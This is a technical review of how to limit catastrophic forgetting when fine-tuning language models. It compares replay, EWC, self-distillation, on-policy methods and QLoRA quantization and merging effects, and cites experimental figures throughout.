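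Their experiments support the argument, at least for full fine-tuning. They taught Qwen2.5-0.5B the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then trained it on 20,000 new people until it knew most of the new facts. First-token accuracy on the old facts was then 25.2% with no protection, 12.6 to 23.2% with EWC at three strengths, and 94.2% when original biographies of the first 100,000 people made up 10% of the training data. EWC also cut exact recall of the new facts from 65.2% to at most 39.7%, so a stronger penalty would probably not have helped. EWC worked well in Chen and Garner's LoRA experiments, which measured predictions on ordinary text, so exact details about thousands of people may be unusually hard to protect this way.

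Wang and colleagues also trained rank-128 LoRA adapters on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, but only with generated replay. The old model generates the replay text by continuing the snippets of new text that receive the most attention. The table shows first-token accuracy.

| Replay share | Old facts, full | Old facts, LoRA | New facts, full | New facts, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
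| 20% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| 33% | 54.9% | 49.9% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 51.4% | 93.7% | 88.2% |

Replay works with LoRA, though somewhat less well than with full fine-tuning. As the share of replayed data grew, LoRA learned fewer new facts, while the number hardly changed with full fine-tuning. This suggests that the adapter was running out of capacity for both the new facts and the replayed data. The experiments include no LoRA runs with EWC, so they don't show that replay beats a weight penalty for adapters, but *GAIN* provides better evidence that it does.

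### When the original data is secret or lost

Self-synthesized rehearsal was an early way to replay data that the user doesn't have. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, designed it for sequences of tasks, with three steps before each new one:

1. Show the original model two examples that resemble the old data, and have it write more in the same style.
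2. Discard the answers it wrote, and have the most recently trained model answer the same questions.
3. Group the results by similarity and keep those nearest the centre of each group.

The original model generates the questions because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt. The latest model generates the answers because it has learned the intermediate tasks.

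In one experiment, researchers trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B on five tasks in a row. The final average score, which measures overlap with reference answers, was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when replaying 10% of the real old examples, and 52.2 when replaying generated examples. Training on all the tasks together gave 53.1. Keeping the real questions but regenerating their answers also worked better than replaying the original answers, so when suitable prompts are available, it is better to replay them with the model's own answers.

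EWC scored 15.9 on one task order, slightly worse than the 17.7 with no protection against forgetting, but its penalty strength may have been poorly tuned. On TRACE, EWC performed almost as well as replaying 2% of the old examples.

Another of their tests more closely resembles preserving a chat model, using Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 instructions. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers fell from 21.1% to 8.8% after training on the five tasks. With rehearsal, which included about 520 generated instructions, it fell only to 19.7%. The method still needed about 50 of the original instructions as examples.

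Later methods generate replay data without examples. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way, had three models write nine answers to each, and kept the one the models rated highest. They then fully fine-tuned Llama on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% replay data. Its average score on four general tests was 39.2, compared with 39.0 before training. Replaying public instruction datasets instead gave averages from 35.9 to 38.8, with most of the loss in mathematics.

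Using a single unfiltered answer from Llama gave 38.8, so the other models contributed little. They could also introduce their own style and refusal rules, which is a reason to leave them out. Ding and Wang report no run without replay, so it isn't clear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-document marker, and it produced research abstracts, stories and code, much like pretraining data. Replaying such text probably protects general knowledge better than it protects chat behaviour. Ding and Wang's generated requests are a closer match for chat. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text but could not get enough variety to reduce forgetting much, so it makes sense to check a sample for repetition first.

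Some developers publish part of their data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix that combines some of Nemotron 3 Super's published post-training data with conversations and reasoning generated by the unmodified model.

### How much replay is enough

Small shares can go a long way. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, replaying 1% of the old examples, or 20 per task, gave an average of 49.7, almost as good as the 50.3 for 10%. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, also recommend 1%, based on 1,500 full fine-tuning runs with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They found that, apart from a small constant, the rise in error on pretraining text is proportional to

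1/(1 + Bp)^α

where p is the replay share and B and α depend on the new data. With their fitted constants, a 1% share removes about 96% of this rise for mathematics problems, 75% for scientific papers and 51% for Wikipedia. A 5% share removes 99%, 92% and 76%. So 1% is a reasonable minimum, and 5% is safer when the user can't measure forgetting carefully.

Long task sequences may need more replay. *SuRe* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.6% when replay dropped from one old example per two new ones to one per sixteen. At the lower rate, replaying old examples that the model predicted poorly, instead of random ones, raised accuracy to 68.4%.

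Making replayed examples 5% of the training data adds little computation. With 100,000 new examples, the total is 100,000/0.95, or about 105,263, so the user needs 5,263 replay examples. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give the general rule that a replay share ρ multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − ρ). Here that means 5.3% more steps, so a 10-hour run would take about 10 hours 32 minutes if old and new examples are equally long. A KL loss adds one pass through the base model for each replayed example, which takes less time than a training step. Generating the replay examples at 500 tokens each would take about 2.6 million tokens, but this only has to be done once.

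Replay can even improve performance on the new task. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites, mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy on that task by up to 4.5%.

### Signs that replay is failing

**Incoherent answers.** If the replayed answers have a different style from the base model's, the adapter has to learn that style as well as the new task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that plain interleaving made answers less coherent as more data was added. A clash of styles is one likely cause. One can check for this before training by measuring the base model's error on the replay text. If the error is high, which suggests that the text is unlike what the model would write, it is better to regenerate the answers or use KL.

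A random sample of old data contains few examples of rare behaviours. If one old example in 1,000 is a harmful request, the 5,263 replay examples will include about five. A 1% replay share would include about one, with a 36% chance of including none. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the old facts was 94.2% when they replayed one biography of every original person, but 82.8% when they replayed two biographies of half of them. If accuracy for the replayed half was still 94.2%, it was about 71% for the people left out.

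An average score can hide such gaps. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that with a fixed replay mix, the kinds of knowledge most prone to forgetting still degraded the most. Its method replays more data from the categories the model is forgetting. Users can do the same by hand if they score each behaviour separately, and they should deliberately add harmful requests to the replay data instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

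**Inherited errors.** Generated text repeats the model's mistakes and leaves out what the model rarely produces. At a 10% share, replaying real biographies kept Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on old facts at 94.2%, while replaying generated ones kept it at only 64.7%. In a test on real-world questions, one generated replay text described an invented species of crab as a delicacy in Mexico. Such errors could build up if each new adapter trains on text from a model changed by the previous adapter. Huang and colleagues also warn that generated examples may contain unsafe content. If the base model complies with 5% of harmful requests, its replay data will include those answers unless the user removes them.

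## Training on the model's own samples

Self-generated replay protects old behaviour, but the model still learns the new task from text it didn't write. It can also learn the task from its own answers, which limits how far its outputs move, even without a penalty in the loss.

### Reweighting answers or importing them

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the log probability of answers y to a prompt x. They differ in where the answers come from:

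supervised: L = −E[log p(y|x)], with y taken from demonstrations

reinforcement: L = −E[A(x,y) log p(y|x)], with y sampled from the model

A is positive for answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same prompt, and negative for worse ones. The second loss uses only on-policy data, meaning data sampled from the current model, so it cannot include an answer the model never gives. The first loss pulls the model toward the demonstration however unlikely the model is to produce it.

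Suppose the base model answers a question correctly in one wording 30% of the time, in a second wording 10%, and in the company's preferred wording 0.1%. The other 59.9% of its answers are wrong. Keeping only the correct samples and rescaling gives 74.8%, 24.9% and 0.2%. The reverse KL from the base model is then log(1/0.401), or 0.91 nats. A model that always uses the company's wording is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats.

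More generally, let s be the base model's probability of answering correctly and p₀⁺ its distribution over correct answers only. Any model p that is always correct satisfies

KL(p‖p₀) = KL(p‖p₀⁺) + log(1/s)

The second term is fixed, so the closest always-correct model is p₀⁺, which is what filtering the base model's own samples produces.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less for this reason. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot control model, to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they trained the language model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, and the robot model with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. Both used a reward that depended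 only on success, with no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts with demonstrations, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models.

The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities, so the results don't depend on one learning rate. With reinforcement learning, the language model's average on six tests of old abilities, including instruction following and programming, hardly changed as it learned. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task accuracy only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

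To find out which kind of change correlates with forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions could solve the task. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic fit explained.

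| Change from the base network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

This is the most direct comparison of the three spaces, and it favours outputs. But the measure matters as much as the space, because L2 distance between outputs did no better than the weight measures. L2 distance treats a fall in probability from 50% to 49% almost the same as a fall from 1% to 0.01%. With two possible outcomes, forward KL is 0.0002 nats for the first fall and 0.036 nats for the second.

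The rival measures were compared only on the image network. On the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation, but no figures were given for weights or activations. In Wu's inflection experiments, forgetting was closely linked to activation drift on the old tasks' prompts, so activation drift may track forgetting better when it is measured on more relevant inputs.

Three further experiments support the idea that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm:

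- Supervised training on labels drawn from the closest perfectly correct distribution forgot less than reinforcement learning did.
- Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.
- On the chemistry task, rewarding correct samples and ignoring wrong ones worked about as well as GRPO. Adding wrong answers as negative examples to training on fixed data did not help, so the benefit came from on-policy data.

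It is less clear why KL on new-task prompts should predict the loss of unrelated abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues offer no mechanism. The relation also doesn't guarantee that a penalty on this KL will work. For example, Chavan and colleagues' penalty on new-task text failed on finance data. For someone training an adapter, the KL is most useful as a warning sign during training, since measuring it requires no old data. It could still not reveal a loss of refusals, which none of the six tests measured.

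The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest reverse KL from its starting point. The proof treats training as two alternating steps:

1. Keep the correct samples, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model.
2. Fit the model to that distribution.

The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and fitting errors with a finite sum. It also assumes that the models form an exponential family that includes an always-correct member. Neural networks generally don't form such a family, as the paper acknowledges, and neither do LoRA updates of limited rank. The proof further assumes that the model gives every answer a nonzero probability, which rules out being correct with certainty, so the result makes sense only as a limit.

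### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01%, a group of 64 samples contains it only about 0.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to teach facts from private documents.

In January 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method that needs only demonstrations. The same model plays two roles. The student sees the prompt alone, and the teacher sees the prompt plus a demonstration. Each training step works as follows:

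1. The student samples one answer to the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the demonstration and an instruction to give a response of its own. It then computes next-token probabilities at every position of the student's answer, without writing an answer itself.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each position.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction α of the way toward the student's.

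The derivation uses reverse KL between student and teacher, but forward KL at each token worked best in practice. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. Minimizing the divergence teaches the student the new task and protects old behaviour only indirectly, because the teacher still answers much as the model does without a demonstration. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with one. The reverse KL from the base model was 0.68 nats for this teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

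Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the model's weights. When they trained it on chemistry, tool use or medicine, self-distillation gave higher accuracy on the new task than supervised fine-tuning and was the only method that did not cause a significant loss of old abilities. When they trained one model on all three tasks in sequence, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once the next task began.

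The method also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. The model then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Reasoning models may benefit most from self-distillation. Supervised fine-tuning on the medical demonstrations, which contained no long reasoning, cut the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, with answers of 4,180 tokens.

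The teacher's quality depends on how well the model can learn from its prompt. On chemistry, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long to train. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

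### When self-distillation forgets more

Six months later, *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the teacher sees a solution or feedback on the student's attempt, and the loss is a symmetrised form of KL. The paper compared SDPO with GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

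SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the base model. By the end of the sequence, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and scored 9.9% on tool use, below the base model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the base model in every category. When the SDPO teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third stage.

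Part of the reason is that the teacher determines what the model learns from the texts that on-policy sampling selects. In the example with three correct wordings, a teacher that always chose the second wording would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, while the closest always-correct model has a reverse KL of 0.91 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that this excess equals the KL between the teacher's distribution and that of the closest model with the same success rate. A teacher that has read a solution may favour that solution's format or reasoning style even when other answers would be just as good.

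The comparison was uneven, though. In the listed settings, SDPO has ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step. SDPO had also learned more on the early tasks before it forgot them. The comparison doesn't show how much SDPO would forget at equal new-task performance. The listed settings also don't include an adapter.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet et al., 2026) varied the method's components separately in 1,200 full-weight training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-3B. Two of the five tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One of these, for example, required them to do arithmetic in base nine without being told to.

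Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers made almost no difference to old abilities, with a median gap of less than one point. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt, so its answers may also be fairly close to what the base model would write, which could explain the apparent conflict with the case for on-policy data. The result fits the earlier finding that supervised training on a reinforcement-trained network's outputs caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. On the contradictory tasks, training on the teacher's answers raised new-task accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's.

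How fast the teacher was updated mattered more. On Qwen, moving the teacher up to 10% of the way toward the student at each step improved learning and lowered old ability by less than half a point at the median. At 25%, every task in the main comparison ended at or below its accuracy before training. The student's errors enter the teacher and then return as training targets. Wang and colleagues partly remedied this by updating the teacher only every ten steps. In mathematics training, this gave an average of 71.8% over five tests, compared with 65.3% for 5% updates at every step.

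Zuin and colleagues found that most versions of self-distillation kept more old ability than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of new-task learning. However, supervised fine-tuning usually reached the highest new-task accuracy, while losing 3 to 21 points of old ability.

Zhu and colleagues retested the January method on four models. The table shows accuracy after training on tool use, followed by the average on five tests of old abilities.

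| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0% / 64.4% | 60.8% / 59.7% | 55.7% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1% / 62.0% | 62.9% / 57.0% | 60.8% / 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6% / 66.0% | 66.0% / 64.0% | 35.1% / 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7% / 63.6% | 62.9% / 60.8% | 63.9% / 59.1% |

Llama retained its old abilities perfectly but became worse at the task it was meant to learn, so the retention is of little use. Its accuracy on biology also fell below its starting level. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early samples in an unfamiliar field are often wrong, and that a teacher's predictions along a wrong answer give noisy guidance. Qwen3-8B-Base instead became worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 33.1%. Its other old scores changed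 little, so an average over general benchmarks would largely hide this loss.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, October 2026) presents a theory more favourable to self-distillation. It models reasoning as a path through a graph, with separate weights for each possible step. The teacher receives hints about only the few difficult steps, so self-distillation changes only the weights for those steps. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights all along the demonstrated path and can overwrite easy steps that other tasks need. The theory assumes that pretraining has already taught the easy steps well and that tasks don't conflict over the difficult ones.

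A LoRA adapter would probably not preserve this sparsity. The update to B is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is the full gradient, and B contributes to every column of BA, so the change to BA is dense even if only a few columns of G are nonzero.

### Restoring instruction following

On-policy distillation can also repair forgetting after it has happened. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, then used on-policy distillation to pull its chat answers back toward those of the original model. The original model served as the teacher and was given no demonstration. Each token's reward was the teacher's log probability minus the student's. This stage used no company documents.

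| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered 4 of the 6 points the mixed model had lost, and company knowledge also rose. But the chat data, a form of self-generated replay, had already prevented most of the damage. The table doesn't show whether distillation could repair the model that fell to 45%. Shenfeld and colleagues applied the same repair after supervised fine-tuning in their January study, and it restored only part of the lost ability.

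Another test shows why it helps to keep sampling from the model during training. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own answers, which should have left it unchanged on average, but its instruction following got worse. They attribute this to chance differences between each small batch and the model's true distribution. Training on these batches changes the model, so the fixed data is no longer on-policy. On-policy distillation instead draws new samples from the current model and trains it to match a fixed teacher, which counteracts the drift.

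### What is known about adapters

*RL's Razor* doesn't mention adapters, and the weight changes that Shenfeld and colleagues examined had full rank. The best evidence on LoRA comes from Thinking Machines. In the document stage, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still lost instruction following. The repair is therefore relevant to adapter users too, but the published repair results don't include a LoRA version.

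LoRA can learn well from on-policy distillation. On competition mathematics, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after supervised training and by 6% after on-policy distillation. In another test, Thinking Machines trained a rank-128 adapter with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the base model. Distillation reached the same mathematics score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Neither test measured retention of old abilities.

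*Denser ≠ Better* provides some indirect evidence that a small update may be enough. After SDPO training on mathematics, Wang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest singular directions of each weight change and halved their strength. The model still scored 50.2% on competition mathematics, retaining 74% of the original gain. Its score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 81.6%. Compressing a finished update is easier than finding a good one under a rank limit, but the result suggests that reducing adapter strength is worth trying before adding a repair stage.

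Adapters also reduce the memory these methods need. For restoration, the original model can act as the teacher when the adapter is switched off. Self-distillation with a moving teacher requires a second copy of only A and B. Averaging the two matrices separately isn't the same as averaging their product, but the difference should be small if the adapter changes slowly.

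## Adapters on a quantized base model

Every remedy so far assumes that the frozen weights are the ones worth preserving, but QLoRA freezes a copy rounded to 4 bits per weight. With the same formulas, the remedies now protect the rounded model instead of the original, and a weight penalty can use up the memory that rounding saved.

### What each remedy costs in memory

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. The scaling constants add only about 0.1 GB, because Dettmers and colleagues quantize those too, which cuts their cost from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. In practice the total is somewhat higher, and a 4-bit LLaMA model of this size took about 5 GB in their measurements. Counting only the stored numbers, the budget is:

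| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, 4 bits | 7 billion | 3.5 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter, 16 bits | 40 million | 0.08 GB |
| Importances and old values for A and B, 16 bits | 80 million | 0.16 GB |
| Fisher diagonal for the full matrices, 16 bits | 7 billion | 14 GB |
| Separate teacher, 16 bits | 7 billion | 14 GB |

Zheng and colleagues' EWC-LoRA needs the full Fisher diagonal. Together with the 4-bit weights, this takes 17.5 GB, more than the unquantized model. It also merges the adapter into the base model after every task, so the weights of a 4-bit base have to be rounded again each time. Penalising the adapter matrices A and B separately takes almost no memory, but it also discourages harmless changes.

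The other remedies fit easily in memory. For a LLaMA-style model, storing 16 protected input directions for every adapted matrix takes about 0.04 GB. A KL penalty needs only an extra forward pass, its comparison text, and temporary memory for the predictions. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the predictions for 2,000 tokens take about 0.26 GB per model.

### The quantized teacher

With the adapter off, the teacher is the 4-bit model. If rounding has lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 85%, the KL penalty pulls the adapted model's rate toward 85%. A user who compares the result only with the 4-bit model would see perfect retention. Activation targets, Fisher importances and self-generated replay text have the same flaw if they come from the 4-bit model.

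How much quantization degrades a model's behaviour varies a great deal. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested two chat models on 1,067 difficult safety questions, with each model compressed by three 4-bit methods. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with two 4-bit methods on 300 prompts per behaviour. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured instruction following in four 4-bit formats people commonly use to run models on their own computers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for one model in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

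| Model and behaviour | 16 bits | 4 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe answers | 93.1% | 84.4–93.3% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safe answers | 84.8% | 76.4–83.1% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, complies with harmful requests | 14.7% | 11.0–19.0% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 45.3–53.7% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
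| Qwen3-4B, follows instructions | 83.3% | 77.7–82.3% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, follows instructions | 78.9% | 77.5–80.3% | Kurt |
| Beam, refuses harmful requests | 88.9% | 88.5% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

With 300 prompts, the rise in harmful compliance from 14.7% to 19.0% could easily be chance, but the 11-point rise in deception probably isn't. The choice of quantizer matters, but the safest one depends on the model. QUIK preserved Llama's safety best but did the most damage to Mistral's. None of these tests used QLoRA's own 4-bit format, so a QLoRA user has to measure the loss of safety directly.

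General benchmarks are a poor substitute for that measurement. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), 4-bit rounding cut a small model's score on grade-school math from 44.0% to 21.6%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 44.3% to 42.2%.

Damage caused by training can also be mistaken for damage caused by rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with QLoRA on ten harmless conversations. Its rate of compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0.3% to 42.3% with a 4-bit base and to 41.7% with an 8-bit one. Because the two figures are so close, training probably caused most of the increase, although confirming this would require a 16-bit LoRA run. To measure the effect of rounding alone, the quantized and 16-bit models should be compared at the same sampling settings. Across six such settings, a 4-bit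 version made without any fine-tuning complied 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points more often than the 16-bit model.

The best way to avoid the problem is to take the targets from the 16-bit model. The user can run that model on the comparison prompts once before training, on rented hardware if necessary, and save the answers to reuse during training. They take up almost no space. The adapter then has to correct the rounding errors as well as learn the new task, so it may need a higher rank.

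Chen and colleagues similarly treated the 16-bit model's answers as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, then trained on these pairs with DPO, updating only the weights that seemed most important for safety. This lowered the QLoRA model's harmful compliance to 2.4%, compared with 26.9% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. However, their default adapter rank was 2,048. At that rank, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself, so the result doesn't show that a small adapter could do the same.

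A better quantizer does less damage to the base model in the first place. *LFQ* (2026) tunes the rounding of the model's last block to match the full-precision model's predictions. With this method, the best 4-bit versions of two Qwen2.5 chat models scored within one or two points of the full-precision models on the benchmarks tested, including instruction following.

LoftQ instead uses the adapter to make up for the rounding. Writing W₄ for the 4-bit weights after expansion to 16 bits, it chooses W₄ and the starting values of A and B together to make

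‖W₀ − W₄ − BA‖

small, so the model starts close to the 16-bit original. But BA is then no longer zero at the start, which affects the remedies. Switching the adapter off removes the correction and leaves a worse teacher than the model that training started from. The user should keep a copy of the starting adapter, which takes 0.08 GB, and switch to that for the teacher's pass. A penalty on the size of BA should likewise measure the distance from its starting value instead of from zero.

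### Merging into different weights

Training fits the adapter to the 4-bit weights W₄, but users often merge it into different weights. Suppose the original weight is 0.34 and the 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1, so the stored weight is 0.30. If the adapter learns to add 0.04, it exactly cancels the rounding error. Merging it into the original 16-bit weight gives 0.38, which is 0.04 too high. Merging it into the 4-bit weight and rounding again gives 0.30, which erases the update.

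Merging the adapter into the dequantized 4-bit weights and keeping the sum in 16 bits gives 0.34, the same value as in training. This is the most faithful merge, and with LoftQ it is the only sensible one, because the starting adapter already contains a correction for the rounding of the base weights. But the merged model takes four times as much memory as the 4-bit one.

In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes when an adapter is merged into a 4-bit model and the result is rounded back to 4 bits. An adapter trained on an NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B to sort bank customers' questions by topic raised accuracy from 49.2% to 93.0%. After merging and rounding to the nearest value, accuracy fell to 55.6%. More careful rounding doesn't necessarily help, because the best 4-bit approximation of a slightly changed weight is usually the old weight. For 99.4% of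 140,000 blocks of weights, the closest 4-bit match to the adapted block was the original block.

GPTQ, which uses sample text to adjust later weights to offset rounding errors in earlier ones, kept 94% of the gain. Even with simple rounding, two much larger models in another 4-bit format lost at most 3.6 points.

An erased adapter can appear successful in a test of forgetting because the merged model has reverted to the base model.

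Merging an adapter can lose much of a small update even when the model's weights are stored in 16 bits. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained an adapter for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to act more reliably in long coding tasks. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values. Merging kept 34% of the update's size in the 16-bit model and 7% in a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, where the 4-bit weights did not change. Their update was unusually small, and larger updates lose a smaller share.

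The part of the update that survives rounding also points in a different direction. In the 16-bit model, the cosine similarity between the intended change and the stored one was 0.26. This is a problem for hard projections, which rely on the update's direction to protect earlier inputs. Suppose a row of weights is (2, 5), the grid is the whole numbers, and the protected input is (2, 3). The update (0.6, −0.4) has no effect on that input, since 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. But the merged row (2.6, 4.6) rounds to (3, 5), a change of (1, 0), which shifts the output by 2. A KL penalty has the same weakness, because it was applied to the model before rounding and the user runs the rounded model.

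The general remedy is merge-aware training, which computes the loss at each step with the rounded sum of base weights and adapter, then updates A and B as if there were no rounding. In Sandha and colleagues' tests, the resulting model solved 69.1% of a set of terminal tasks. A plain adapter trained with the same data and loss solved 63.5% after merging, about the same as the base model's 63.3%. The comparison doesn't include the plain adapter's score before merging, so part of the gap could have a cause other than merging. In Li and colleagues' experiments, merge-aware training reduced the loss from merging to at most 0.2 points.

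Other methods restrict the adapter so that it merges exactly. *QA-LoRA* (2023) gives all the weights in a group the same correction, so merging changes only the group's stored offset. NVFP4 has no such offset, so Scale-QLoRA trains the groups' scaling constants and leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged. It's unclear how these restrictions affect forgetting, since Li and colleagues scored only the newly trained tasks.

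Keeping the adapter separate avoids the merge, but in one measurement by Li and colleagues it made text generation 24% slower. A separate adapter may also not take full effect. Sandha and colleagues found that 16-bit rounding of each layer's output left one at 40 to 50% of its intended strength in a smaller model, and that their serving software had silently ignored 80 of another adapter's 232 modules.

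### Few direct tests

Among continual learning methods, replay has been tested most clearly under QLoRA. In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on language understanding, then mathematics, then code, with the base model at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Replaying 0.1% of the old examples raised the language understanding score after the mathematics stage from 45% to 65%. With 20% replay, the average language understanding score was 79.0% with the 4-bit base and 77.9% with the 16-bit base.

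Without replay, the 16-bit model forgot more than the quantized ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise acts as a regularizer. That is possible, but they ran each setting once and used one learning rate for all three precisions. They also say both that quantized models need less replay and that these models are highly sensitive to how much is used. The experiment supports using replay with QLoRA, but it is weak evidence that rounding prevents forgetting.

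Sandha and colleagues come closest to testing an output penalty. They penalised drift in the model's reasoning from the base model with the adapter off, using

k(R) = eᴿ − R − 1

where R is the average difference between the two models' log probabilities over all the reasoning tokens in one coding session. Instruction following fell by only 0.8 points in the version with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. But the plain adapter had the same penalty, so comparing the two doesn't show what the penalty contributed. Averaging first also lets a rise at one token cancel a fall at another, which makes this version a poor choice for refusals that depend on a few tokens.

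No published tests seem to measure forgetting with a 4-bit base for EWC on the product BA, hard projections or activation penalties. *CACHE-UK* (2026), which edits facts in quantized finance models, notes that EWC and rehearsal weren't designed for that kind of edit. There also seems to be no comparison of 16-bit and 4-bit teachers for the same adapter, although it would be easy to run. For now, replay and KL penalties on the 16-bit model's answers are the most sensible choices, mainly because they take little memory and use the right model as the target.

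### Checks before and after merging

1. Before training, give the 16-bit and 4-bit models the same harmful requests and instruction-following tests, with the same sampling settings. If the 4-bit model is clearly worse, take the targets from the 16-bit model or try another quantizer.
2. After training, score the unmerged adapter on the new task and on every behaviour to be kept. These scores are the baseline for the merge.
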